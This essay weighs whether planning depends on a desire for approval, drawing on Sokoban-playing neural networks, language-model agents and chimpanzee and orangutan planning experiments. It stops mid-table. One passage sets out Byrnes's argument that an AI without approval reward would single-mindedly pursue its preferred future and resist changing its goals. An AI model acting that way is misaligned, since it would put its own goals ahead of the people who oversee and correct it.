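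Curiosity also fades when there is nothing left to discover. It might lead the farmer to plant his first sapling and come back in spring to see how it was doing, but he will learn nothing from digging his two-hundredth hole. So curiosity seems better at supplying knowledge than at sustaining years of effort. A mind that found no reward in approval would have to rely on something like Byrnes's ladder to sustain that effort.

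### Learning to plan by planning

A reader of Schmied's essay proposed that a brain could also learn to plan from the success of its own reasoning. If it reasons about a short task and the result is better than expected, it relies on reasoning a little more and uses it on slightly longer tasks, where it works again. Each success reinforces the habit of thinking ahead rather than any particular act, and this can happen within minutes. An animal that looks for a safe branch before climbing towards a beehive learns that looking first is worthwhile, and it might later look first in other situations.

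Schmied replied that a "Reason module" doesn't sound like a real thing and asked the reader to be more specific. The reader had also suggested that a person keeps a plan in mind while carrying it out, so it is still there when the reward arrives. Schmied said this assumes the plan already exists, when the hard part is explaining how it came to exist.

Another commenter thought both sides were partly right. A person learning chess hears from others that good players look several moves ahead, then improves by playing and seeing which kinds of looking ahead win games. The commenter added that what improves may be the person's beliefs about what works, since people don't seem able to reward themselves by thinking the way a cookie rewards them when they are hungry.

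Chess players can't show whether the habit of thinking ahead could arise without advice, because they all grew up among people who think ahead. But programmers can build a learner from scratch and control everything it learns from.

### Plans inside a puzzle player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player must push every box in a small warehouse onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to play it using only points from the game: 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, minus 1 for pushing it off again, and a small penalty for every step. They gave the networks no search procedure, separate model of the rules, demonstrations of how to play, or praise for good moves.

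After a billion steps of practice, the best design solved 99% of levels it had never seen, against 84% for a rival system that did have an explicit model of the game. It trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% when Guez and colleagues gave it levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when they prevented it from moving for up to ten steps at the start, a delay that would not have helped a set of fixed reactions.

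Still, a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore examined a network of this design using linear probes, which are simple formulas that read information from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, they used the probes to predict whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed a connected route from each box to a target, well before the network had made the moves.

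Bush and colleagues could watch these routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network began with an obvious but blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. When they kept the network from moving for five steps, the routes better predicted what it eventually did.

A network might contain a plan without using it, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activity to mark the short route as one it would never take. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the network walked the long way round in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way round in 80.6%. Random edits of similar size produced these results in only 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

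In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could read the future moves of boxes from a similar network up to 50 steps ahead, with more than 90% accuracy. They also found that the network sometimes walks in circles before making a move it can't undo. Its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the circling seems to give it more time to plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later described the same network's planning mechanism in more detail.

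The two groups disagree about how much the network evaluates its plans. Bush and colleagues interpret the abandoned routes as signs that it evaluates a plan and improves it. Taufeeque and colleagues found very little evidence that it holds several plans at once and picks the one with the highest value, though they have low confidence in this negative result. Under either interpretation, the network plans in the sense used here, at least within its game, because its prediction of a distant outcome changes what it does now. A learner can therefore acquire a planning procedure from its own results, without a teacher, a model to copy or any approval, which is one specific answer to Schmied's question about the "Reason module".

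But the Sokoban world is tiny. The playable area is eight squares by eight, all of it is visible to the network, there are four possible moves, and the rules never change. Guez and colleagues ended each level after 120 steps, or two minutes at one step a second. They used a discount factor of 0.97, so a reward 50 steps away kept 22% of its weight, and the network earned a point for each box along the way. The network that Bush and colleagues studied took 250 million steps to train, or about eight years at one step a second. They say nobody has yet answered whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

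*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes similar anticipation in simulated foragers that learn a world model, and compares it with planning in animals. But foraging, like pushing boxes, is a single kind of task, and Schmied expects his animal to excel at such tasks, so he could accept all these results. They count against his suspicion that planning is always a set of borrowed behaviours, but they do not show whether a learner could extend its own planning to a week or to a very different kind of problem.

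### Agents that learned from people

Some language models can handle long and varied tasks. They learn by predicting text, and can then write programs, run them and act on the results. They can now finish some programming tasks that would take a person hours or more.

Schmied counts language models as support for his argument. In a note he added in 2026, he agrees that they pursue coherent goals in complicated programming tasks, think of new options and break tasks into parts. But he says they do this by imitating human patterns of planning, and that later training reinforces the right ones. Developers did not find a simple core of agency and build it in. He thinks people became planners in much the same way.

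However, we can't tell from these agents whether planning requires social reward. The people who wrote the text they were trained on had a human appetite for approval. Whether or not people needed that appetite to invent ways to plan, the text contains those ways, and a model can copy them. Both sides would therefore expect a model trained on the text to plan well.

Developers also use human approval directly to train language models. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The model may feel nothing, but the ratings play the role that reward plays in Schmied's argument. So language models have both the products of human social life and a version of social reward.

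Byrnes agrees with Schmied that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation. But in his February 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he denies that any human or animal learns this way. A language model that has learned to predict the next word can output its prediction. A child who predicts what her mother will say is predicting sounds, but to say it herself she must send commands to her larynx. Children do copy their parents, but they have to work out how, and they need a motive to try. If Byrnes is right, the success of language models is weak evidence about how people came to plan.

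One commenter replied to Byrnes that developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, so older findings about where the models' abilities come from may no longer hold. If agents learned to make their longest plans by practicing tasks and being rewarded for success, they would resemble the Sokoban network more and Schmied's teenager less. But they would still have trained on human text first. The evidence against Schmied would be much stronger if an agent that had never read human text learned to carry out varied projects over days from task reward and curiosity alone.

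### What remains when approval is gone

Schmied expects that a mind without the human desire for approval would be excellent at getting rewards within reach, such as cake from the fridge, but would never plan ahead to order a cake. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes argues almost the opposite, that an agent without approval reward would choose its actions mainly to bring about the future it prefers. He expects it to plan more single-mindedly than most people do, and thinks psychopaths are somewhat like this.

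He thinks people mostly want to have whatever desires would impress their friends and idols, so their goals change as their company changes. An agent that only wanted cake, he reasons, would have no such reason to change its goals. It would want to keep wanting cake, because if it stopped, it would get less cake. It would also have no reason to reject a plan merely because others found it strange.

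When a reader suggested that approval might explain much of what humans can do, Byrnes disagreed, saying that approval has more to do with what people want than with their ability to get it. His example of this ability was someone who enjoys a restaurant and goes back a month later. After a single good meal, the person makes a plan that includes walking to the bus, allowing for the holiday timetable, and going round some roadworks, and the plan almost always works the first time. Schmied could accept all of this and still say that the person learned about timetables and going out to restaurants from other people.

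Byrnes also supports his prediction with experience of AI programs that learn from reward or search through a model. He says such programs pursue their objective by any available means unless programmers make a deliberate effort to prevent it. But in many of these programs, the designers supplied the search. MuZero, for example, learns a model of its environment and then applies a standard search algorithm to it, as Bush and colleagues describe. MuZero shows how a planner behaves without reward from approval. Schmied asks whether a learner without that reward would come to plan at all. The Sokoban networks did, but they are much less general than the minds Byrnes's prediction is about.

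Byrnes's account of ordinary people also gives Schmied some support. Byrnes claims that approval almost always motivates the first step for the medical student and the saver, which is odd if the thought of the outcome can sustain a plan by itself. His cake example raises the same issue. When he imagines ordering the cake while feeling sick, he gives two explanations of how he manages it. The valence of the cake may outweigh the nausea, or he may picture himself as someone with good foresight who makes sensible decisions. The second explanation sounds very like approval reward, so a mind without approval reward would have only the first.

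Byrnes could answer that the desire for approval is so strong in most people that it hides weaker motives, which would take over if it disappeared. Schmied would say that the only other motives are appetites for things close at hand. Evidence from ordinary adults can't settle this, because they have both the desire for approval and the appetites, and they grew up surrounded by other people's plans.

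History doesn't settle the question either. Byrnes points out that humans have kept the same brain design since the Pleistocene and have invented language, science and industry with nobody to copy them from. He credits people's ability to pursue outcomes they want. Schmied would credit much of this progress to selection among habits that nobody fully understood. Selection could plausibly have produced orchards, since many villages could try many ways of growing fruit, but it explains the first Moon landing poorly, because there were no earlier landings to select from. However, the engineers who planned the landing cared about approval as much as anyone, so their success can't show what a mind without that motive would do.

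The two views lead to different predictions about an animal that learns well, cares little for approval and once ate ripe figs from a tree an hour's walk away. Byrnes would expect it to work out when the figs will next be ripe and set off in time, even if it had just eaten. Schmied would expect it to go when it was hungry or happened to pass the tree.

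## What is the case that chimpanzees cannot plan in general?

Chimpanzees are natural candidates for testing these two predictions because they eat figs, learn quickly and are, with bonobos, the closest living relatives of humans. Many psychologists doubt that a chimpanzee would set off for the fig tree before it was hungry. Suddendorf and Corballis set out an influential version of this doubt in 2007. They divided foresight into three grades according to the kind of memory each uses.

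The simplest grade is procedural prospection, a learned reaction to a present sign of something to come, like a dog's response to a dinner bell. Semantic prospection uses general knowledge, which an animal can recall without a sign and apply in a new setting. A chimpanzee that knew figs ripen after the rains could go looking for figs without any sign of them. Episodic prospection, also called episodic foresight, would let a chimpanzee picture itself arriving at a particular tree tomorrow and finding a rival already there.

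Suddendorf and Corballis accept that many animals have the first grade and that some have general knowledge they can act on. One of their examples is Panzee, a chimpanzee who had learned to use symbols. She showed a person where to find some food outside her enclosure by touching the symbol for the food and pointing to the place, which the person hadn't known. This shows that she knew where the food was, but not that she remembered anyone hiding it, just as people can know where their car keys are without remembering putting them there. Apes that have learned symbols haven't used them to mark tense, or to tell stories about what happened to them or what they expected to happen.

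On this view, the missing grade is the episodic one, which Suddendorf and Corballis think needs many abilities at once. They compare it to a theatre production, which needs a stage, a playwright and a director as well as actors. Great apes seem to have the stage, because they can keep an imagined situation in mind alongside the real one, as in pretend play. There is much less evidence that they can combine ideas into endless new scenarios or compare one imagined future with another. Suddendorf and Corballis also knew of no animal that deliberately practises for a particular event it expects. A chimpanzee might therefore fail to plan for several reasons unrelated to a weak desire for approval.

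They also described the evidence that would change their minds. An experimenter could let an animal drink its fill and then give it a chance to secure a drink for a later situation that would make it thirsty. To show that the ability transfers, the same animal would have to pass versions involving hunger, thirst and temperature, in different places and over different intervals. When they wrote, nobody had run such a test.

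They said that nobody could yet firmly conclude that other animals lack mental time travel. They also allowed that great apes might have foresight limited to their current needs. Such an ape could work out how to get grapes tomorrow as long as it wanted grapes today.

Chimpanzees could lack general planning and still be agents, although Schmied's phrase "general planning or agency" doesn't separate the two. A chimpanzee that pushes a stem into a termite mound does so because there are termites inside. It changes its grip when the stem bends, and it leaves if the mound turns out to be empty. It acts for a reason even if it can't ask whether the reason is good or weigh it against what it will want next month. People also often act without this kind of reflection. The doubt about chimpanzees is how far ahead their reasons can extend and how many kinds of goal they can cover.

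### Saving a token for a later trade

An animal that can plan in general should be able to plan for a trade as well as for using a tool. Dufour and Sterck (2008), in *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task*, tested both in chimpanzees that had learned to trade tokens for food with a person. In the trading test, the chimpanzees could collect tokens from among other objects, but the person came to trade only an hour later. All of them failed. In a similar test with a tool they could use later to get food, three of them planned successfully.

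Dufour and Sterck concluded that chimpanzees can plan, but only when the outcome depends solely on their own behaviour. If they are right, this is good evidence against *general* planning, because the ability doesn't carry over from one way of getting food to another.

The failure is strange, though, because the chimpanzees had exchanged tokens for food many times. They might have passed without thinking about the future at all, just by picking up what had brought them food before. Osvath and Persson (2013) point this out in *Great apes can defer exchange*, and say that Suddendorf and Corballis later cited the result as a sign of how poor great apes' foresight is. Osvath and Persson suspected that something about the exchange had gone wrong, so they tried it with two chimpanzees and two orangutans at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden.

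Their token was a strip of bent metal. Before training, none of the apes preferred it to the other objects, which were a wooden rod, a piece of rope and a piece of cloth. Both chimpanzees chose the rod 12 times out of 15. The apes then took 5 to 14 practice trials to learn to trade the metal for about a fifth of a banana.

In one version of the test, a person held out a tray with the four objects and the ape could take only one. In the other version, the objects lay on the floor of an empty compartment, and the ape had 15 minutes to take away whatever it liked. Fifteen minutes after the choice, a different person appeared somewhere else, held up the banana and asked for the metal.

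| Ape | Tray: chose the metal | Tray: traded it | Floor: took the metal | Floor: traded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manda (chimpanzee) | 9 of 13 trials | 9 times | 12 of 12 trials | 6 times |
| Maria-Magdalena (chimpanzee) | refused to take part | – | 7 of 12 trials | 7 times |
| Naong (orangutan) | 12 of 13 trials | 11 times | 7 of the 8 trials he entered | 7 times |
| Dunja (orangutan) | 11 of 14 trials | never | never entered | never |

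Chimpanzees can therefore choose a token, keep it for a quarter of an hour and trade it. It is harder to tell whether they do so because of the coming trade. Osvath and Persson concede that the choice and the trade may have had separate causes. An ape might take the metal token because metal had become attractive, and later hand it over because someone was asking for it.

In the tray version, Manda chose the metal only once in her first five trials, then in all of the last eight. She may have been learning a routine, but she may equally have been learning to expect a trade, since no animal can plan for a visitor it has no reason to expect. Maria-Magdalena showed the opposite pattern in the floor version, taking the metal in seven of the first nine trials and in none of the last three.

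A shorter delay could partly explain why these chimpanzees did better than Dufour and Sterck's. Osvath and Persson argue that the exact length hardly matters once the delay outlasts short-term memory. But if chimpanzees discount delayed reward even roughly as steeply as a learner with a discount factor of 0.999 per second, the ones in Sweden had much more reason to bother with the token.

Osvath and Persson prefer an explanation based on experience. The keepers at Furuvik regularly trade food for objects that they want out of the enclosure, so most of the apes had years of practice with people as trading partners. Unlike a nut tree, a person may not be there next time, or may not give food in exchange. An ape may have to learn that people are reliable before it has a reason to keep anything for them. Osvath and Persson say it would be interesting to know what experience Dufour and Sterck's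 chimpanzees had.

Osvath and Persson report other suggestions from Dufour and Sterck. Chimpanzees might find a cooperative exchange harder to understand than competition. Or a chimpanzee that came without a token might remember the person who refused to feed it, but fail to connect the refusal with its own choice an hour earlier. That would be a credit assignment problem much like the one Schmied describes, although his involves delays of a week.

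If chimpanzees fail because they have to rely on a person, we might expect other apes to fail too. *Bonobos and orangutans, but not chimpanzees, flexibly plan for the future* (Bourjade, Call and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 apes with a delay of 30 minutes. In the exchange condition, a person would trade food for any tokens the apes brought back. In the release condition, nobody would trade, so the apes had no reason to carry tokens. An ape that merely liked tokens would carry them in both conditions.

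Eight of the 13 apes brought tokens back at least once when they needed them, and the chimpanzees seemed less successful than the others. Three apes, all bonobos or orangutans, brought tokens back significantly more often when there would be a trade than when there wouldn't. This is some evidence against the idea that planning grows with sociability, since orangutans live much less social lives than chimpanzees.

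The release condition makes this a better test of planning than the Swedish study, where Manda and Maria-Magdalena could never leave a useless token behind. Having a human partner can't be an obstacle for apes in general, though chimpanzees might trust people less or have had less practice at trading. A lack of training doesn't explain the failures either, because Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees had plenty of it. But with 13 animals divided among several species, one or two unusual individuals can make a species look better or worse at planning than it is. The token studies give some reason to think that chimpanzees are poor at this kind of planning, but little evidence that they can't do it at all.

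### Setting the paddles before touching the food

Planning can also fail over a few seconds, if an animal has to do something useful before it does the obvious thing. In *A novel test of planning ability*, Tecwyn, Thorpe and Chappell (2013) built a box to test this. They tested bonobos and orangutans but not chimpanzees, so the study bears on chimpanzees only by analogy.

The box held eight paddles on three levels, which the apes could turn using handles on the front. It had four exits at the bottom, a white one that was open and three black ones that were blocked. A piece of fruit or bread lay on one paddle. In the first experiment, that paddle was flat and all the others sloped. When the ape turned the flat paddle, the food slid all the way down, and the ape lost it if it reached a blocked exit. In the harder trials, the ape had to turn one or two of the lower paddles before touching the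 one with the food.

In 93% of trials, the nine apes turned only the paddle with the food on it. They solved only seven of nearly 300 trials that required setting one paddle in advance, and none of the more than 200 that required setting two. Those seven successes may have been luck, because the orangutans turned irrelevant paddles about as often as relevant ones.

The second experiment used the same box with every paddle flat. The food now stopped at each level, so the ape could always turn the paddle under the food and then look again. Five of the ten apes beat chance in every kind of trial that Tecwyn and colleagues could analyse, and three more did so in all but one kind. Yuno, an orangutan who hadn't taken part in the first experiment, solved 15 of 16 trials that needed three turns. In some of these trials only one route worked, so an ape turning each paddle at random would have succeeded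 in them one time in eight.

Tecwyn and colleagues conclude that great apes can plan step by step but not in advance. They acknowledge that in the second experiment, the apes no longer had to plan ahead, but they also no longer had to resist the food right in front of them or understand how a sloping paddle would steer it. So the apes may have failed the first experiment because they lacked self-control or didn't understand the mechanism well.

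Poor self-control could plausibly explain the apes' failures, because reaching for food is a very strong habit. A delay of only two seconds helps young children avoid the wrong response in several other tests, and some monkeys and apes choose better between quantities of food when tokens stand in for it. Tecwyn and colleagues suggest trying both changes with the paddles. However, apes in some earlier experiments let food pile up for several minutes before taking it, so they can wait when waiting is all they have to do.

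An ape could solve many of the trials in the second experiment by always turning the food towards the open exit, so the success may be less impressive than it looks. But the apes didn't rely on this rule alone, as Tecwyn noticed orangutans sometimes turning the first paddle away from the exit and getting the food there by another route. Chimpanzees have shown something similar to step-by-step planning in mazes on a computer screen, where they chose a path at each junction using one feature, such as the direction of the goal.

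Even if chimpanzees also failed with the paddles, Schmied's argument wouldn't explain the failure, because the food arrives seconds after the first turn and he expects his imagined animal to do well when rewards are that close. If apes really couldn't set a paddle first, that would suggest they lack something else, such as self-control or the ability to work backwards from a goal. It would also make them doubtful examples of an animal that learns as well as humans do.

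### One reward and two exits

Planners also need to prepare for more than one possible future. Someone walking to the bakery under a grey sky may take both sunglasses and an umbrella. Redshaw and Suddendorf introduced a simple test of this ability in 2016. An experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and the participant can't predict which of the two exits it will fall from. To be sure of catching it, the participant has to put a hand under each exit.

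*Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* reports that four-year-olds cover both exits on this test from the first trial onward, while two-year-olds rarely cover both at first. Some two-year-olds learn to do it after several trials, but others go back to covering one. Researchers take consistent success from the first trial as a sign of insight and gradual improvement as a sign of trial and error. Elephants tested alone performed much like two-year-olds.

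Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) sum up their results for five chimpanzees, five orangutans and four monkeys in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* In one of the studies, published in 2017, a person dropped the reward down one of two separate tubes instead of a forked tube. Three of the chimpanzees, one orangutan and one capuchin monkey covered both exits at some point without being shown how, but all of them later went back to covering only one. Redshaw and Suddendorf infer that the animals could cover both exits but didn't see that this guaranteed success, since an animal that saw this would have no reason to stop.

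A chimpanzee might use only one hand because it finds the two-handed posture uncomfortable and gains little from it. One hand already catches the reward half the time, so the second adds only half a reward per trial on average. Lambert and Osvath (2018), in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, therefore examined whether the test was reliable. They sometimes dropped two rewards at once, one down each of two parallel tubes. A chimpanzee then had to make the same two-handed movement to catch both, but there was no uncertainty about where they would fall. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare* describes a similar control for children aged two and a half.

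According to Redshaw and Suddendorf, the chimpanzees covered both exits on 24.4% of trials with two rewards and on 3.4% of trials with one. These figures support both sides. The chimpanzees missed a guaranteed reward on about three-quarters of the trials with two rewards, so covering both exits doesn't come easily to them. But they did it about seven times as often when they knew that something would fall from each tube. Three of them learned to use both hands on at least nine of the last ten trials with two rewards, yet later did so on only 17% to 58% of trials with one.

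The comparison isn't quite fair, because using a second hand earned a whole extra reward when two fell but only half a reward, on average, when one fell. Redshaw and Suddendorf think the incentive to use both hands was stronger when one fell, because one hand already guaranteed a reward when two fell. It is hard to say which difference would matter more to a chimpanzee. Still, the movement alone probably doesn't explain the failure, because the three chimpanzees who had mastered it often didn't use it.

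### Guarding two platforms

Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2021), in *Chimpanzees consider alternative possibilities*, argued that the tubes were the wrong test for apes because catching things with both palms doesn't come naturally to chimpanzees. In two experiments, they instead hid a piece of apple in one of two containers, and they interpreted the results as evidence that chimpanzees consider both places. In these experiments the chimpanzees didn't know where the apple already was, whereas in the tube test the outcome hasn't happened yet.

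In a later experiment, reported in *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes* (2023), Engelmann, Völter and colleagues tested how 15 chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda dealt with an undecided outcome. Each chimpanzee sat in front of two tilting platforms, each holding a piece of food. A human competitor dropped a stone down a tube above them. If the stone hit a platform that the chimpanzee wasn't holding steady, the platform tipped and the food rolled to the competitor. With a straight tube, the chimpanzee could see which platform the stone would hit, but with a forked tube, the stone could hit either.

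The chimpanzees held both platforms in 73% of trials with the forked tube and in 49% with the straight one. When they held only one, they kept both pieces of food 86% of the time with the straight tube, so they usually knew which platform was in danger. With the forked tube this fell to 47%, about what they would get by guessing. They didn't become more likely to hold both as the trials went on, or after losing a piece of food, so there was no sign that they learned the answer during the test.

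Engelmann and colleagues offer several reasons why these chimpanzees did better than earlier ones. They were competing for food, which often improves chimpanzees' performance. They were also protecting food they could already see, and they had practised holding both platforms before the test.

Redshaw and Suddendorf doubt that this shows an understanding of alternatives, because the chimpanzees also held both platforms in half the trials where only one was in danger. I think this objection is weaker than it sounds, since the chimpanzees lost nothing by holding the second platform and a cautious animal might do it anyway. The first-trial figures are more troubling. Seven chimpanzees held both platforms on their first trial with the straight tube, and eight did so on their first trial with the forked one. They had already watched six stones fall through each tube, so if they understood the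 fork, the difference should have appeared immediately. But one trial from each of so few animals is weak evidence that there was no difference.

Redshaw and Suddendorf also suggest a simpler explanation. The forked tube had an exit above each platform, which may have drawn the chimpanzee's attention to both pieces of food. The chimpanzee could have held both platforms because it wanted both pieces, without thinking that the stone would fall on one or the other. The original tube test had only one reward, so this explanation can't apply to it.

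Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) agree in their reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, that the two exits might have drawn attention to both platforms. They answer the other point with an earlier experiment, in which chimpanzees stopped searching after finding a reward in the first box. An animal that simply wanted whatever was in both boxes would have opened the second too.

They also separate two difficulties in the original test. The participant must realise that the reward could come out on either side, and then think of covering both exits. A chimpanzee might manage the first and fail at the second, and practice with the movement would help only with the second. But they admit that their own results with chimpanzees are mixed. In another of their experiments, one place was certain to contain a reward and another only might. The chimpanzees didn't choose as if they understood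 the difference.

### Some chimpanzees use both hands

More recently, Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues returned to the tube in *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually-exclusive possibilities and collective context strengthens this behavior*, testing 21 chimpanzees, also on Ngamba Island. Their tube was an upside-down U with its ends 60 centimetres apart. The chimpanzees first practised catching food from a straight tube with one hand, and watched food fall from the two ends of the U. Each then had 18 trials alone.

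Warren and colleagues expected individual chimpanzees to fail, and wanted to see whether two could succeed together by covering one end each, even if neither could imagine both outcomes. But 11 of the 21 chimpanzees covered both ends by themselves at least once. Four did so in at least half their trials, and one did so in all 18. That chimpanzee meets the standard researchers apply to four-year-olds, which is to use both hands from the first trial and never go back to one.

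The pairs shared the tube in only 12 of 684 trials. But after the sessions in pairs, eight chimpanzees covered both ends in at least half their solo trials, up from four before. Warren and colleagues think competition made the chimpanzees try harder. They found no significant effect of the number of trials a chimpanzee had completed, which counts against practice as the explanation, although the chimpanzees had practised as well as competed.

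"Spontaneously" may also be too strong a word. Engelmann and colleagues had taught chimpanzees at the same sanctuary to steady two platforms at once, and if any of them later took the tube test, they would have started with a useful habit. A chimpanzee could also match one hand to each exit without considering which outcomes are possible, as Redshaw and Suddendorf say of children.

Even so, these results weaken the evidence from the earlier failures. Suppose that about four chimpanzees in 21 would reliably use both hands. A random sample of five chimpanzees would then include none of them about 35% of the time, because (17/21)⁵ is about 0.35. Redshaw and Suddendorf's two studies tested five chimpanzees in total, so their results are quite compatible with a species in which a minority can pass.

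The tube test also has a very short planning horizon. In Warren and colleagues' version, the food fell five seconds after the experimenter held it up. A person who considered only the most likely future could still order a cake a week ahead, though the plan would fail if the bakery unexpectedly closed. Preparing for alternatives makes plans more robust, but it is a different ability from acting for something far in the future.

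### What can a failed test show?

Dunja, the orangutan who never traded her metal strip, shows why failures are hard to interpret. She chose the metal from the tray in 11 of 14 trials, but each time she went back to the male orangutan next door, and he took it from her. She scored zero because she completed no trades, although she may have known what the metal was for. Osvath and Persson suggest that she may have valued the male's company more than a piece of banana.

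An animal can fail a planning test because it doesn't understand the apparatus, doesn't expect the person to return, can't resist the food or doesn't care enough about the reward. A failure is more informative if the same animal passes a second test that differs only in not requiring it to look ahead. The tests here come close to this standard to varying degrees. Bourjade and colleagues changed only whether a trade would follow. Lambert and Osvath kept the movement the same but changed the number of rewards, and Tecwyn and colleagues changed three things.

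Chimpanzees could plan very well with tools and still lack general planning if they couldn't plan in other domains. So the most useful failures come from animals that succeed in one domain but fail in another where they have the same knowledge and motive. Dufour and Sterck's comparison of tools and tokens is the best candidate among these experiments, but the tool is reliable, while the tokens depend on a person who might not come back.

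The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis can't explain these failures either, because the apes presumably wanted the food both when they had to prepare for it and when they could get it. If they really couldn't save a token or set a paddle, they have trouble planning even for wants they already feel. But they may have failed only because of distrust or impatience, in which case the failures aren't evidence about planning for future needs.

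Schmied's argument predicts more specifically that chimpanzees should do worse as the delay gets longer. The token studies fit this prediction but don't isolate the effect of delay. Chimpanzees succeeded at 15 minutes, did poorly at 30 and failed completely at an hour, but each delay was tested on different chimpanzees, with different training and different experience of people. Delay also can't be the whole explanation, because three of the chimpanzees that failed with tokens did look ahead when the object was a tool.

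## Do apes save and make tools for later use?

In a tool-saving test, an animal has to choose a tool that it can't use yet and keep it until it becomes useful, often hours later. The psychologist Endel Tulving modelled this kind of test on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams that she is at a friend's birthday party, where the guests who have brought a spoon get chocolate pudding, but she hasn't brought one. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. The tool test that three of Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees passed is a version of Tulving's test.

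*Planning Primates* (Osvath, 2010) sets out Tulving's three requirements. A current need must not be what prompts the animal to take its "spoon". The animal must pick up the spoon away from the place where it will use it, so that nothing there prompts the choice. And the spoon must meet a need that arises only later. Osvath adds that the girl in Tulving's story is a slightly odd model for a planner, since she apparently can't tell a dream from a real party.

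### Grapes after an hour, or after a night's sleep

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, ran the first well-known test of this kind on apes. According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, they taught five bonobos and five orangutans, but no chimpanzees, to get fruit out of a device with a tool. Once an ape knew how the tool worked, they blocked the device and gave the ape five minutes in the room with a set of tools. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* says two of the eight tools were suitable. The ape then spent an hour in a waiting room while someone cleared away whatever it had left behind. When it returned, the device was unblocked, but the ape could get the fruit only if it had brought back a suitable tool.

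The apes took suitable tools and brought them back more often than expected by chance, but their success varied greatly. Dokana, a female orangutan, succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. Science News' *Mental Leap* gives an average of seven successes in 16 for the six apes in this experiment, with a low of two, while Live Science reports an overall rate of about 30%. One orangutan brought back the wrong tool and then shaped it into one that worked.

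Mulcahy and Call then extended the delay to 14 hours, including a night's sleep. Dokana succeeded in seven of 11 attempts. A bonobo called Kuno succeeded in eight of 12, better than he had done with the one-hour delay. His improvement suggests that delay itself wasn't the obstacle, but practice on the shorter version may have helped him. Two gifted apes also can't show how the typical ape copes with a longer wait.

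In these two experiments the apes chose their tools in full view of the food, so hunger may explain their choices. In a third experiment, Mulcahy and Call removed the device while two bonobos and two orangutans made their choice, and used juice as the reward. The apes again took the right tool more often than chance. They also brought back more right tools than wrong ones, but Osvath notes that this difference wasn't statistically significant.

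An ape might also carry a tool because food has tended to follow, without expecting to use it. To test this, Mulcahy and Call gave four other apes the same choice, but with no device there when they returned. Any ape that returned with the right tool still got a reward. Two of the apes never brought the right tool, and the other two seldom did. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the apes that succeeded with the device had saved their tools because they would need them.

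The control is ingenious, but it changed the apes' experience with the tool as well as what they could expect an hour later. Osvath points out that these four apes had never used the tool to get juice. They had less reason to find it attractive, whatever they expected. A better comparison would use apes that knew the tool well and had learned that the device was gone for good. The control is also weak evidence on whether apes can connect picking up a tool with a reward an hour later, because the two that never brought it back never received the reward and so had no chance to learn the connection.

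Suddendorf had a different objection to the whole study. The apes might have wanted the food throughout the hour, and so have been acting on a present need. That matters for the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis but much less for general planning, since a hungry hunter can plan too. In Science Update's *Ape Planning* (2006), Call himself said that the apes' thinking about the future didn't have the depth or sophistication of ours.

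### A hose for fruit soup

Mathias and Helena Osvath published a more demanding version in 2008. They tested two chimpanzees, Linda and Maria-Magdalena, and an orangutan, Naong, at Furuvik Zoo. Maria-Magdalena and Naong later took part in the token test there. A keeper sucked fruit soup through a 70-centimetre hose from a bottle inside a box, then handed the hose over. Each ape put it back in the bottle and drank the half litre of soup. This was their only training with the hose. The next two times the box appeared, they had no hose, like the girl at the party without a spoon, and could only look at the box.

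After one practice choice, the test began. The apes could take one object from a tray that held the hose, a rope, a bamboo stick and a knotted sling. They chose in a room from which they couldn't see where the box would stand, then went back to the enclosure they shared with other apes. The box arrived 70 minutes later.

The three apes took the hose in 41 of 42 trials. Three others that had never used it each took it in only two or three of 14 trials, about as often as if they had picked at random. The first group had more trouble keeping the hose than choosing it. Linda's infant ran off with several, and Naong ruined two by carrying them in his mouth, but the group still got a working hose to the box in 34 of the 42 trials.

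The second experiment added a grape, the apes' favourite fruit, to the tray, and they could still take only one thing. Many researchers test for future needs by letting an animal eat or drink its fill first. Osvath thinks this is the wrong approach, because a person who isn't thirsty may fill a water bottle from general knowledge, without imagining thirst. He preferred to make a present want compete with a future one.

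In the third experiment, the apes first chose the hose from the original tray. They then immediately chose again, this time between another hose, a grape and the useless objects. Osvath and Osvath reasoned that if the apes wanted hoses simply because they associated them with soup, they should often want the second one too.

In the fourth experiment, a different tool replaced the hose in each of 12 trials. The apes chose from four objects on a tray, which they could look at but not touch beforehand. One was an unfamiliar object that would work as a straw, such as a hard pipe. Two were unfamiliar objects that wouldn't, such as a toy car or a broken wristwatch. The fourth was a bamboo stick the apes had used before to get honey. The working tools were all shorter than the hose, and some had square or triangular holes.

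| Ape | Took the hose, no grape on the tray | Took the hose over a grape | Took the grape when already holding a hose | Took the unfamiliar tool that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda (chimpanzee) | 14 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 10 of 12 |
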